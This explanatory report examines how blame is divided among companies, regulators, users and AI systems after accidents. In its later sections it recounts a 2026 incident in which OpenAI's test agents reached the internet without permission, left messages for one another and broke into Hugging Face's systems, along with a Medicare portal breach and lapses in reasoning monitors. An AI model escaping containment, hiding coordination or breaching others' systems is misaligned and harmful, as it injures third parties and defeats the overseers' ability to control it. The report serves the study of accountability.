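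The second Boeing 737 MAX crash, in Ethiopia in March 2019, brought the FAA into the dispute within days. China grounded the plane the next day, and many other countries followed before the FAA did. A week after the crash, the Seattle Times reported that the FAA had left much of the plane's safety assessment to Boeing's own employees. American law allowed this, and the FAA had done it for years, partly because Boeing had more engineers who understood the planes.

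Formal inquiries again added detail to what reporters had already published. In October 2019 an international panel of aviation regulators found that the FAA had not known enough about the software to judge it properly, and saw signs that Boeing had put undue pressure on employees doing the FAA's work. In September 2020 a House committee blamed Boeing for bad technical assumptions and for withholding information, and the FAA for very weak oversight. It found that FAA managers had overruled their own experts in Boeing's favour. Congress tightened the rules on delegation that December.

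The FAA did have one good excuse, because a regulator can't act on information that a company hides from it. In a January 2021 settlement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its employees had deceived the agency about the software, although a jury later acquitted the only one charged. The excuse is weaker because the FAA had chosen to rely so heavily on Boeing, and it doesn't cover the months after the first crash, when the FAA knew about the danger.

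This history shows when journalists and investigators turned on the FAA. It doesn't show how ordinary people divided the blame.

### Fukushima, 2011

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut power to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. Its cooling systems failed, and three reactors melted down. The operator, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), said the tsunami was beyond anything it could have expected. Japanese law exempts nuclear operators from paying for damage caused by an exceptionally grave natural disaster, but the government refused to apply the exemption and so treated TEPCO as responsible for the damage.

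That August, the public learned that TEPCO's engineers had calculated in 2008 that a tsunami of more than 15 metres could reach the plant, which made the company's explanation much harder to believe. TEPCO had given this figure to the regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, only days before the disaster, but scientists had told one of the agency's panels in 2009 about a huge tsunami that struck the same coast in the ninth century.

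The response to the Fukushima nuclear accident exposed both the plant's operator, TEPCO, and its regulator to blame. TEPCO took two months to confirm that the reactors had melted down. A spokesman for the regulator had raised a possible meltdown on the second day, and the agency soon replaced him at its press briefings. People also learned that the regulator belonged to the ministry responsible for promoting nuclear power. In August 2011 the government replaced the head of the agency and decided to move nuclear regulation out of the ministry.

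Japan's parliamentary inquiry reported almost a year after that. It called the accident man-made and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO. By then the regulator was already being abolished. Reinhardt's *First-Hand Experience and Second-Hand Information* cites a 2012 report in the Economist that trust in Japanese institutions "had plummeted". This general loss of trust doesn't show how people divided the blame between TEPCO and its regulator.

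### Does blame reach the regulator only after an inquiry?

| | Deepwater Horizon | Boeing 737 MAX | Fukushima |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early targets | BP above all, then the government | Boeing, the airline and the pilots | TEPCO and the government, with the tsunami as an excuse |
| What the response revealed | BP could not stop the leak for months | The FAA let the plane fly after one crash | TEPCO and officials were slow to admit the meltdowns |
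| When criticism reached the regulator | Within about five weeks | Within days of the second crash | Within months |
| When a major inquiry reported | After about nine months | Seven months after the second crash | After about 16 months |

In all three accidents, critics attacked the regulator well before a major inquiry finished. The hypothesis is closer to the truth if "inquiries" includes journalism, leaks and early hearings. Each time, evidence of ignored warnings or close ties with the company accompanied the criticism. But people remember these accidents partly because the regulators turned out to be so bad. Less famous accidents at well-supervised companies might follow a different course.

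The hypothesis also implies that blame shifts from the company to the regulator, but the Deepwater Horizon polls suggest that people blame both. BP kept most of its blame while the regulators also received a good deal. Miller and Reeves's 100-point scale could not have shown this, because raising one party's share meant lowering another's. Researchers who want to know whether a regulator's failure excuses a company should let people rate each one's blame separately.

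Official inquiries may have less influence on blame than governments hope. In two experiments with 474 British citizens, Sulitzeanu-Kenan (2006) found that appointing a public inquiry did not make people hold a minister less responsible for a policy failure, and that people did not trust an inquiry's report more than other judgements. They found a report credible if they could accept what it said. An inquiry that clears an unpopular regulator might therefore persuade few people who already blame the regulator.

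Blame can also stay mainly with the company. The Swiss authorities had a chance to prevent the failure of the bank Credit Suisse, and in 2023 they arranged for its rival UBS to take it over. finews.asia's *Little Public Support for a Super-Sized UBS* reports a poll in which two-thirds of respondents objected to the takeover, but they were angrier at Credit Suisse's executives than at politicians or regulators, and some 77% cited mismanagement.

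In Cyprus, by contrast, voters surveyed by Poullikka mostly blamed the 2013 banking crisis on the national central bank, which supervised the banks, and on the banks themselves. They did not hold the government of the time or its predecessor primarily responsible. The central bank's governor did not stand for election, so blaming the central bank may have protected the politicians who did.

The clearest evidence that people don't always blame the company first comes from a study of layoffs. Brutger and Guisinger (2021), in *Framing Layoffs*, gave almost 6,000 Americans and Canadians news about General Motors closing factories, and varied the explanation among causes such as foreign competition, costly government policies and changing markets. People readily shifted blame from the company to the government, without an inquiry or evidence of ignored warnings. However, a factory closure is a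 business decision that the government may have influenced, while a faulty product is more obviously the manufacturer's work. The experiment shows that a good explanation can shift blame away from a company, but it probably doesn't show that an AI company could do so as easily after deaths.

People's expectations of a regulator may explain some of these differences. In *Public Accountability beyond Institutional Control*, Fornerod, Weissmueller and colleagues (2025) asked 1,652 Swiss citizens about crises caused by mismanagement at private companies. People blamed public institutions more if they believed those institutions had helped cause the crisis and could have controlled it, or if they expected the institutions to govern such risks. The study was not a full experiment, so people who already blamed an institution may have exaggerated its power to help. Still, the results fit the Path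 Model.

A narrow law may not protect an AI regulator from blame. California officials could say that the attack on Hugging Face fell outside the state's reporting rules, but people who expect the government to control such dangers might blame it for writing the rules so narrowly.

### What can a blamed regulator say?

In *Damage control*, Aleksovska, Salomonsen and colleagues (2025) tested five responses a regulator could give after the media accuse it of failing. It could stay silent; admit the problem but offer an excuse, such as a lack of resources; admit the problem and justify its conduct; accept responsibility and apologise; or accept responsibility and promise action. The 1,568 Danish participants read about food safety, data protection or financial regulators that had been either too lax or too strict.

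Staying silent generally did less for trust than responding, and offering a justification or a plan to fix the problem seemed to help most. Accepting responsibility did not seem to be the deciding factor. The results varied with the regulator and the kind of failure, so none of these responses works reliably.

This doesn't necessarily contradict Miller and Reeves, because the leaders in their study all promised repairs, whether or not they accepted blame. The Danish participants also judged agencies rather than elected leaders, and the researchers measured trust rather than approval. People may learn less about anyone's character from an agency's apology than from a leader's.

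A better explanation may not reduce blame. In the Swiss study, people blamed public institutions just as much when the institutions accounted well for their conduct as when they did so poorly. The health regulator in the ambulance case might regain some trust by publishing a plan to test every future update before it goes live, which would probably help more than citing its backlog as an excuse. But the patients' families could believe the plan and still blame the regulator for the update it never tested.

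## How do people divide blame among an AI system, its developer and its user?

Many people blame an AI system itself for harm, even though it can't pay damages. Some of that blame might otherwise have gone to the company that built it, the person using it or even the victim. After an industrial accident, by contrast, people divide blame among companies, officials and workers, who can apologise, resign or pay damages. Few people would have blamed the Deepwater Horizon rig itself. Two experiments from 2026 measured how people divide blame when an AI system is involved.

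### A hacked bank

In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) gave British and American adults stories in which a widely used AI system breaks into hundreds of accounts at a fictional bank. Participants rated each party's blame separately from 0 to 100. They also rated how much each party had caused the losses and how well it could have foreseen them.

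In the first study, with 50 participants, a user called Henry Brown asked the AI to "generate money quickly", and the AI decided to hack the bank. Participants gave the AI an average blame rating of 78 and Brown 45. They most often explained their ratings by citing what each party had intended or could foresee.

The second study, with about 160 participants, varied how much Brown decided. When he ordered the AI to hack the bank, average blame was 47 for the AI and 87 for him. When he asked only for money, it was 74 for the AI and 50 for him, much as in the first study. In a third version, Brown only told the AI about his political ambitions, and it set out to gain money and influence without being asked. Average blame was still 73 for the AI and 49 for Brown.

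That last figure is surprising under the Path Model of Blame, because Brown had little duty or capacity to prevent the hack. But the average may be misleading, since participants disagreed widely about him. Some probably blamed him heavily and others hardly at all.

The third study swapped the roles. When the AI asked for money and Brown chose to hack the bank, average blame was 94 for Brown and 26 for the AI. Brown got about 20 points more blame than the AI had received for the same choice. When the AI ordered the hacking and Brown obeyed, average blame was 87 for Brown and 57 for the AI. People blamed the human more whether he gave the criminal order or carried it out. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see an AI that follows an order as less free to refuse than a person would be. However, they recruited participants for the two studies separately, and the second group was about seven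 years older on average, so the roles may not explain the whole difference.

### Adding a developer

The fourth study added the company that developed the AI. In one version, the company's own tests had shown that the AI could suggest attacks on banks, but the company released it anyway to beat its competitors. In the other, the company had not tested the AI properly. The table compares average blame with and without the developer.

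| What the user did | Developer in the story? | AI | User | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered the hacking | No | 47 | 87 | – |
| Ordered the hacking | Yes, and it ignored its test results | 49 | 88 | 78 |
| Asked only for money | No | 74 | 50 | – |
| Asked only for money | Yes, and it tested poorly | 68 | 36 | 82 |

When the user asked only for money, adding the developer lowered the user's average rating as a cause from 51 to 38. The AI's rating fell by about 6 points, which could be due to chance. Carro and Lagnado conclude that the developer's presence reduces the causal role people give to the user but not to the AI.

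The evidence for this contrast is weak. The drop for the user was only just statistically significant, and a direct comparison found no reliable difference between it and the drop for the AI. When the user ordered the hacking, adding the developer did not lower the user's causal rating or blame at all.

Carro and Lagnado also suggest that adding a human party affects only how people judge the other humans. Their fifth study fits this poorly. It had no developer but described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned the hack and a tool that carried it out. When the user asked only for money, splitting the AI this way lowered the user's blame from 50 to 28, a larger fall than adding a developer had caused. Perhaps having any third party to rate, human or not, makes the user seem less important.

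The results are clearer for the developer, which people blamed heavily. They blamed it about as much for testing poorly as for ignoring a known danger, so a company might gain little by avoiding testing in order to plead ignorance later. That comparison is only suggestive, because the user also behaved differently in the two stories. The high blame ratings also count against the "responsibility gap", the idea that people who deploy sufficiently autonomous AI may no longer be held responsible for what it does. But the developer was careless in both stories, so the study can't show how much people would blame a careful one.

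### When the system can't legally be at fault

The 199 mock jurors who helped Nguyen and colleagues test the Path Model also showed where blame for an AI system goes once jurors can no longer assign it any. Each of them judged two of four stories, which involved a fake kidnapping, a weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and deleted business records. The experiment had three phases:

1. Participants divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, its user and the AI itself.
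2. The researchers told them that the AI was not a legal person and could not be at fault. Participants then divided the fault among the other three.
3. Participants learned how the law would turn their percentages into payments, and divided the fault again.

In the first phase, 36% of participants put some fault on the AI in at least one story. This seems low compared with the bank study, where average blame for the AI never fell below 47 when the AI did the hacking, perhaps because Nguyen and colleagues had first trained their participants in legal tests of fault and any points given to the AI reduced someone else's share. Their stories also concerned accidents, while the AI in the bank stories committed a crime. People who saw more of a mind in the AI systems they used every day were hardly more likely to blame the AI in the stories.

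Blame leakage is the movement of blame from an AI system to its user or victim once people learn that the system cannot legally be at fault. Three participants who gave the same first answer about the leaked manuscript show how the researchers calculated it:

| | Victim | Company | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer of all three | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Second answer, participant A | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
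| Second answer, participant B | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Second answer, participant C | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

The first method assumes that the company should take over all of the AI's fault:

leakage = AI's first share − increase in the company's share

Participant A raised the company's share of the blame by 15 points, so the leakage was zero. Participant B raised it by 7, so the leakage was 15 − 7, or 8 points. Participant C lowered it by 10, so the leakage was 15 + 10, or 25 points.

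The second method assumes that everyone's share should grow by the same proportion. The three human or corporate parties started with 85% of the fault between them, so dividing each share by 0.85 gives expected shares of 11.8% for the victim, 47.1% for the company and 41.2% for the user. Participant B's answer matches these figures apart from rounding, so nothing leaked. Participant C gave the company 17.1 points less than expected, and that amount leaked to the victim and the user.

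Participants blamed the AI in 97 of their first answers. Allowing for small differences, the first method shows leakage to the victim or user in 71 of these (73%). The second method shows it in 26 of 95 (27%). It excludes two answers that put all the fault on the AI, which left no other shares to scale up.

The first method depends on a view about what ought to happen. Nguyen and colleagues note that employers are generally responsible for their employees' mistakes and manufacturers are often responsible for defective products, but the researchers don't fully commit to treating AI companies the same way. Participant B did nothing to favour the company over the user. American courts also usually divide an insolvent defendant's share among the other parties in proportion to their fault. The 27% is therefore the better estimate of how often people shifted blame towards users and victims.

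Even that may be too high. Participant C's revised answer differed by 25 points from the first method's result, but C had originally given the AI only 15 points of blame, so C must also have changed their mind about the company. The researchers told everyone that the AI could not be at fault, so there was no control group to show how many people would have revised their answers anyway. About a quarter of the answers that blamed the AI were about the kidnapping and weight-loss stories, in which the company had done nothing to cause the harm, so it makes sense to give the company little of the AI's share.

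When leakage does occur, it can cost the victim a lot of money. Suppose the victim of the leak lost $100,000 and each defendant pays only for its own share of the fault. Under participant A's second answer, the victim could collect $90,000, including $55,000 from the company. Under participant C's answer, the victim could collect $75,000, including $30,000 from the company. If the user had no money, the victim would get only the company's part.

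Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability for companies and users who are careless with generative AI, so that a victim could collect the whole award from the company. This would help when blame shifts to a user who can't pay, but it wouldn't restore money the victim loses by being assigned more of the fault.

The third phase suggests that jurors would rarely invent fault to make a rich company pay. After participants learned about a rule with a sharp cut-off, only 10 of 258 answers crossed it, compared with 3 of 131 among people who had not learned about such a rule. One participant raised a company's share of the blame from 10% to exactly 51%, the point at which it could owe the whole award, and justified this by assuming that the company had assured the user the manuscript would be safe. The story never mentioned such an assurance, so this answer seems to match Alicke's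 theory that people bend the facts to fit the verdict they want.

### The nearest human

The shift of blame to users resembles a pattern that *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes in real accidents. The person closest to an automated system takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the technology's reputation. The term comes from a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

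One of Elish's main examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The operators thought there was too much water and turned off the emergency pumps, which made the accident much worse. But the control room gave them misleading information about the water, and managers had ignored problems with a clogged pipe for weeks. Less than two weeks later, the Los Angeles Times blamed the accident primarily on "human error" in a front-page headline. Elish sees a similar danger that blame will fall on the safety driver of the Uber self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018.

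These cases show how officials and journalists explained accidents, but they don't measure how much the public blamed anyone. Carro and Lagnado's fourth study offers a rough test. In the version where the user asked only for money, he ignored the developer's instruction to supervise the AI and went grocery shopping. That made him an obvious candidate for the crumple zone, but participants gave him an average blame rating of 36, compared with 82 for the developer.

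Participants in that study learned about the developer's poor testing and the shopping trip at the same time. After a real accident, the first reports may mention only the person at the controls. Elish notes that people kept blaming the Three Mile Island operators even after expert reports described the wider problems.

In the ambulance case, the human dispatchers could easily have become a moral crumple zone if the governor had kept them but given them too little time to check the AI's ratings. The governor removed them instead, which saved money but left fewer people to share the blame.

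### Are people less outraged when an algorithm does wrong?

*Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination* (Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, 2022) tests whether people react less strongly to an algorithm's wrongdoing than to a person's. In one of its eight studies, 770 Americans read about a technology company that hired almost no women because their applications were given lower scores. Some participants read that an algorithm had scored the applications, and others read that a human had.

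Outrage at the discrimination averaged 61 out of 100 for the algorithm and 73 for the human. People thought the algorithm was less motivated by prejudice, which seems to explain the gap. Technology workers in Norway were also less outraged by an algorithm than by a human, especially those who said they knew more about AI, so the effect doesn't seem to come from ignorance of how algorithms work.

Whether the company benefits is less clear. In another study, outrage at the company averaged 65 after discrimination by an algorithm and 60 after discrimination by a human, a difference that could be due to chance. Many participants already disliked the use of an algorithm before they heard about any discrimination. When people in a further study compared two companies, they judged the one with the algorithm slightly less harshly, but also gave it less credit when its screening had helped women.

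In court, a company might gain more from having used an algorithm. In the last study, 225 men rated the company's liability for intentional discrimination. Their ratings averaged 49 when an algorithm had screened the applications and 67 when a human had. But the law in the story required proof of intentional prejudice, so the participants may have been applying it sensibly.

Motive also matters more in discrimination than in most AI failures. People are unlikely to suspect the ambulance system of ill will toward stroke patients, so there is less reason to expect a similar gap in that case. Experiments on driving have given mixed results. Nguyen and colleagues cite one in which people blamed an automated car less than its human driver when both made mistakes, and another in which they blamed automated drivers more than human ones.

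### Does a company gain by saying that its model "went rogue"?

How to divide the blame became a practical question in July 2026, after OpenAI's models escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, the media researcher Johannes Klingebiel accused OpenAI of shifting the blame to its technology, summarising its message as "it went rogue, so it's not us to blame, it's the model". The security expert Marcus Hutchins told the same outlet that the real story was OpenAI's recklessness in reducing safeguards and not monitoring the models closely enough.

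The social scientist Hannes Cools similarly said in NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* that people had decided to switch off the safeguards and that the models had followed their instructions, which called for complex attacks. But Colin Shea-Blymyer, a security researcher at Georgetown University, said that the models had carried out the hack by themselves, as far as anyone could tell, and had apparently chosen the target.

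Both descriptions can be true. Apparently nobody told the models to attack Hugging Face, but people designed the test and weakened the safeguards. A company can therefore accurately say that its model acted on its own while leaving out the human decisions that matter most for blame.

Some evidence suggests that describing an AI as having a mind of its own could help a company. Carro and Lagnado cite a 2024 study by Joo in which people who saw more of a mind in an AI blamed it more and held the human involved less accountable. But Bigman and colleagues found that describing a hiring algorithm as having its own tastes and opinions made it seem more prejudiced without changing people's outrage. The developer in the bank stories also got plenty of blame when the AI chose the crime by itself. If people already know a company was careless, it probably can't protect itself much by saying its model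 acted independently.

Saying a model "went rogue" could even make things worse, because it suggests the company lost control of something dangerous. People may ask why the company ran the test at all. Klingebiel thinks AI companies have fed the public backlash against them by talking about how powerful and dangerous their products are. If so, the phrase could spare one company some blame for an incident while making people more hostile to the whole industry.

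None of the experiments described here tested how a company's response to an incident affects blame. Participants never learned whether the company had disclosed the failure quickly, apologised or compensated anyone. The experiments also left out regulators.

An experiment could directly test whether saying that a model has "gone rogue" reduces blame for the company. All participants would read about the same failure, but the company's statement would vary. Some would read that the model had gone rogue, others that the company had failed to contain it, and others only the bare facts. They would rate how much they blamed the company, the user and the AI separately, then do so again after learning that the company had switched off safeguards. The second ratings would show whether any initial reduction in blame for the company lasts once people know about that decision.

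## How AI companies and governments handled real incidents, and whom the public blamed

The experiments on AI and blame end with the harm, before anyone has to disclose or repair anything. OpenAI had to do both in July 2026, after hundreds of AI agents (programs that pursue a task with little human direction) got out of a test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. A real incident like this shows what people complained about and whom officials chose to pursue, but it has no control group, so it can't isolate the effect of a company's response.

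### The Hugging Face attack as a record of response

Most of these dates come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the first notice from Hugging Face, the victim.

- **Late May:** An OpenAI team notices an agent leaving messages for other agents, and agents reaching the internet without permission. The people who will lead the company's response in July don't learn how serious this is.
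- **5 July:** The agents' activity has caused an outage, and OpenAI opens a security incident. It repairs the affected service without recognising the wider problem, then resumes its hacking tests.
- **About 11 to 13 July:** Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face detects the intrusion and stops it.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face tells the public, although it doesn't know whose model was responsible. It reports the attack to the police, advises users to replace their access tokens (which work like passwords) and apologises for any disruption.
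- **19 to 21 July:** A security alert leads OpenAI to the agents. It connects them to the attack on 20 July, and announces its role the next day.
- **28 and 29 July:** OpenAI adds that the agents also got into four accounts on four other online services during the attack, and that its models entered a few more accounts in other tests. It names its outside advisers.
- **26 August:** OpenAI publishes a full technical report, and outside reviewers publish their own.
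- **16 November:** California sues OpenAI.

OpenAI went public two days after its alert, which was quick compared with Equifax's 40 days. But the announcement came about eight days after the attack and eight weeks after OpenAI's staff first saw agents misbehaving. The full account came 36 days after the announcement.

How OpenAI found out is also disputed. In its first announcement, OpenAI (2026) said that its own security team had discovered the activity. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* (2026) reports that sources told Reuters the company had no idea until Hugging Face's notice of 16 July. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* gives a third version, in which OpenAI claims that Hugging Face told it. In all three versions, Hugging Face had already stopped the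 attack before OpenAI knew about it. That probably matters more than which message arrived first when judging how carefully OpenAI watched its agents.

The warning signs in May matter more for blame than the days in July. California alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" them, which are different faults. People would ask why OpenAI chose to keep testing if it understood the warning, or whether it should have noticed the warning if it missed it. OpenAI's account supports the explanation that it missed the signs, but the company has an obvious interest in people believing that.

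### Complaints of delay and praise for candour

Three days after OpenAI's announcement, Helen Toner called for "far more details" so that others could learn from the attack. John Schulman, who co-founded OpenAI and later left, wanted a detailed transcript. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that the company was still investigating (Forlini, 2026, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*).

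A company can have good reason to say little at first. When Hugging Face published its first notice, it did not yet know how far the attack had affected customers, and it said so. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, considers this the right level of certainty for that stage and points out that the public account changed because the evidence did. This justification is weaker for some of the questions people asked OpenAI. For example, OpenAI presumably knew from the start what task it had set the agents.

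On 21 July, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, praised OpenAI's collaboration, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). On 25 July, he called for "radical transparency" and said he had asked OpenAI for $100 million in computing power to help build cyber defences. These reactions are consistent, since a company can cooperate well after an attack and still owe something for it.

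OpenAI gave a much fuller account on 5 August, when two of its staff spoke at Black Hat, a security conference in Las Vegas. They said the company had used 3 million hours on specialised AI chips to investigate. *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (Forlini, 2026) cites experts who put the value of that computing at between $4 million and $15 million. Forlini reports that many people praised OpenAI's candour, but that many viewers of the talk found the details more unsettling than they had expected.

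Miller and Reeves found a similar combination when leaders accepted blame for a disaster. Participants sometimes blamed the leader more but still thought better of him. Nobody appears to have measured both reactions to OpenAI, so the resemblance may be superficial. The people who praised the company may also have been security specialists, who value technical detail more than the public does.

Some of what OpenAI disclosed gave people better grounds for blaming it. OpenAI already monitored most of its internal coding agents with software that checked their written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it had not run the software on these hacking tests. It concluded that the current version of the software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. In the Path Model of Blame, this is evidence that OpenAI had the capacity to prevent the harm,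 much like the unused seat belts in the study Malle and colleagues cite. Delangue called constant monitoring of this kind "101", meaning the basics.

OpenAI's remedies went beyond an apology. It paused a type of training on its newest models and kept its largest planned training run on hold. It began separating tests more strictly from the internet and from each other. Staff who receive one of the most severe alerts must now stop the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. OpenAI also gave Hugging Face access to its models for use in defence. When Ablon and colleagues surveyed people who had been notified of data breaches, respondents most wanted organisations to make sure a similar failure could not happen again. OpenAI's measures aim to do that, but it will take time to show whether they work.

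### Outside reviewers and state investigators

OpenAI let two outside groups examine what the agents had done. Two people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) states that, apart from the removals marked in the text, OpenAI removed no information important to the investigators' conclusions.

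That makes the outside reviewers' account of the agents more credible than OpenAI's alone. But their task was to understand the agents' behaviour, so their work doesn't settle whether managers had been negligent. A careful outside review can improve the evidence about an incident without covering the decisions that matter most for blame. The same day, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) still listed things the company had not disclosed.

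State officials had already started asking about those decisions. On 4 August, a coalition of 15 states demanded OpenAI's records of when it learned of the attack, how it investigated, and how it prepared its public statements (*MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face*, 2026). So they were investigating the response as well as the attack. Iowa Attorney General Brenna Bird said that OpenAI had "so badly managed a security test" that its tool attacked another company. The Alabama Attorney General (2026) issued a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence, on 24 August, and California issued one on 30 September.

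Bird and Alabama's Steve Marshall are Republicans, while California's Rob Bonta is a Democrat. Voters of both parties criticised BP after the Deepwater Horizon spill, and officials of both parties have found OpenAI just as easy to criticise. All three attorneys general are elected, and investigating an unpopular company can win them credit. It also carries less risk than asking why their own states had no suitable rules.

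### What California alleges

California's lawsuit mainly accuses OpenAI of testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards and of misleading the public by promising that it tested its models under strict control. California calls the testing a public nuisance, meaning an interference with rights that many people share. Bonta rejects the idea of a model going "rogue" and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable".

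California also complains that OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted messages, according to Johnson (2026) in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*. Some of the publications that earned OpenAI praise for candour may therefore have counted against it in this investigation. Investigators want the original records, partly to check whether the blog posts left anything out.

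OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). A company could reasonably publish only its serious cases, so the gap doesn't prove concealment. But outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI did that without details of the other incidents, which California says the company has refused to give it.

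OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified, and he pointed to the technical and independent reports (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). His first argument may make OpenAI look no worse than its rivals, but it also gives people a reason to want stricter rules for all of them.

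The financial penalty could be small. California is asking for $2,500 for each violation by each of two OpenAI organisations. If a court counted 80 losses of control as one violation each, the total would be $400,000 (80 × 2 × $2,500), which is probably less than a tenth of the value of the computing OpenAI used to investigate. A court could count far more violations, such as one for each customer who read a misleading promise. California also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations and a judge to order it to change its practices, which could cost much more.

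None of this has gone to trial. The lawsuit is good evidence that a detailed public account does not protect a company from officials, but it can't show that candour was useless, because OpenAI might have faced more or earlier lawsuits if it had said nothing and someone else had identified its models.

### Cruise and the missing twenty feet

The 2023 Cruise case shows more clearly how an omission can change who gets the blame. Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. On the night of 2 October, a human driver hit a pedestrian, knocking her into the path of a Cruise taxi, and fled. The taxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet while she was trapped underneath.

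At first the other driver seemed clearly at fault. Cruise's early public statements described the first collision and the taxi's braking, but left out that the taxi had then dragged the pedestrian. The company met regulators the next day and later insisted it had shown them the whole video. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it had seen only the part up to the taxi's first stop, and had learned about the dragging from another agency.

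Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that staff had meant to play the full video, but that a poor internet connection probably kept some officials from seeing it clearly. The staff knew about the dragging but did not mention it, and had planned to rely on the video to show it.

The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, 22 days after the crash. Cruise then stopped its driverless service nationwide and recalled 950 cars. Its chief executive resigned in November. A year later the company agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine for giving federal regulators a false report. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

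The omission was one of several causes of Cruise's collapse. The department suspended Cruise both because its cars were unsafe and because the company had misrepresented them. Dragging an injured person would have been a serious fault even if Cruise had reported it immediately. The company was also losing a great deal of money. But although someone else started the crash, Cruise became the main subject of the investigation within weeks, largely because of its own account of what happened.

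A regulator could also take away Cruise's permits, but no California official had equivalent power over OpenAI's internal tests. That may be one reason the state went to court four months after the attack.

### A health portal and three cases at Anthropic

Disclosure took much longer in another OpenAI incident. In June 2026, one of the company's agents breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and nobody told the Australian government until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

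Such strong words about so little damage suggest that officials cared about more than harm, though the prime minister may have been objecting to the break-in itself, the delay or both. The reason for the delay also matters. OpenAI may have known in June and kept quiet for three months, or it may have discovered the breach only when searching old records, in which case the main fault was poor detection, as in May. In late July, OpenAI had said it had found nothing else as severe or as large as the attack on Hugging Face. That could still be true, but anyone it reassured had reason to trust the next such statement less.

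Anthropic searched for similar failures after the Hugging Face attack and disclosed the three it found. It could choose when to disclose them, and by then OpenAI had already received most of the attention. California's lawsuit does not name Anthropic, possibly because officials rewarded voluntary disclosure, considered the three cases less serious, or just singled out the first company to have such a failure.

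| Incident | Delay | Who disclosed it | Remedy | Official reaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise crash, October 2023 | Cruise met regulators the next day but did not mention the dragging | Cruise reported the crash; regulators publicised the dragging | Halted driverless service and recalled cars | California suspended its permits after 22 days; fines followed |
| Medicare portal, June 2026 | About three months | Nobody told the government until September | OpenAI's stricter controls on testing after July | The prime minister called it "completely unacceptable" |
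| Hugging Face, July 2026 | About three days for Hugging Face to tell the public, and eight for OpenAI to identify itself | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | Paused training, isolated tests and extended monitoring | A letter from 15 states, subpoenas, and California's lawsuit |
| Anthropic's three cases, 2026 | Anthropic found them only after the Hugging Face attack | Anthropic | Reviewed its own tests | Not part of California's lawsuit |

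Shorter delays did not reliably bring milder reactions. Cruise spoke to regulators within a day but received the quickest and heaviest penalty. Speed seems to have mattered less than what the company told officials and whether they later found it incomplete. Four cases are too few to establish this, though, especially since only the Cruise case involved a serious injury.

### Whom did the British public blame?

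The public may react differently from officials. In August 2026, YouGov asked people in Britain about incidents in which AI systems gained unauthorised access to the internet and to other organisations' computers during internal testing. A majority (56%) said the company that built and deployed the system bore the most responsibility, while 14% chose the individual researchers or engineers, 8% the government or regulators, and 7% the company whose systems the AI had breached. Another 14% did not know.

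Between 55% and 58% of each age group blamed the company. People over 65 were more likely than others to blame the engineers (21%, compared with 10% to 14%).

These answers add up to 99%, so respondents apparently had to choose one culprit. The AI was not an option, which probably raised the company's share. Carro and Lagnado's participants often blamed the AI heavily when they could, and some Britons who would have done the same may have chosen the company instead. YouGov also describes its question as about who should be held "most accountable", but reports the answers as who "bears the most responsibility", so the result is ambiguous, as polls about responsibility usually are.

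The question was about incidents of this kind in general. It didn't separate people who knew OpenAI had identified itself from people who didn't, so it can't show whether OpenAI's response raised or lowered blame.

American pollsters mostly asked about things other than blame. In September, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. People can fear AI without deciding who is at fault for a particular failure, so the British figures have no close American equivalent here.

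### Why people who don't blame regulators still want regulation

Only 8% of Britons put most of the responsibility on government, but 61% supported stricter government regulation of how companies test AI, and 64% wanted companies to be legally liable for damage their systems cause. Fewer supported independent audits before deployment (42%) or industry self-regulation (24%). At least 53% therefore wanted stricter testing rules without putting most of the responsibility on government.

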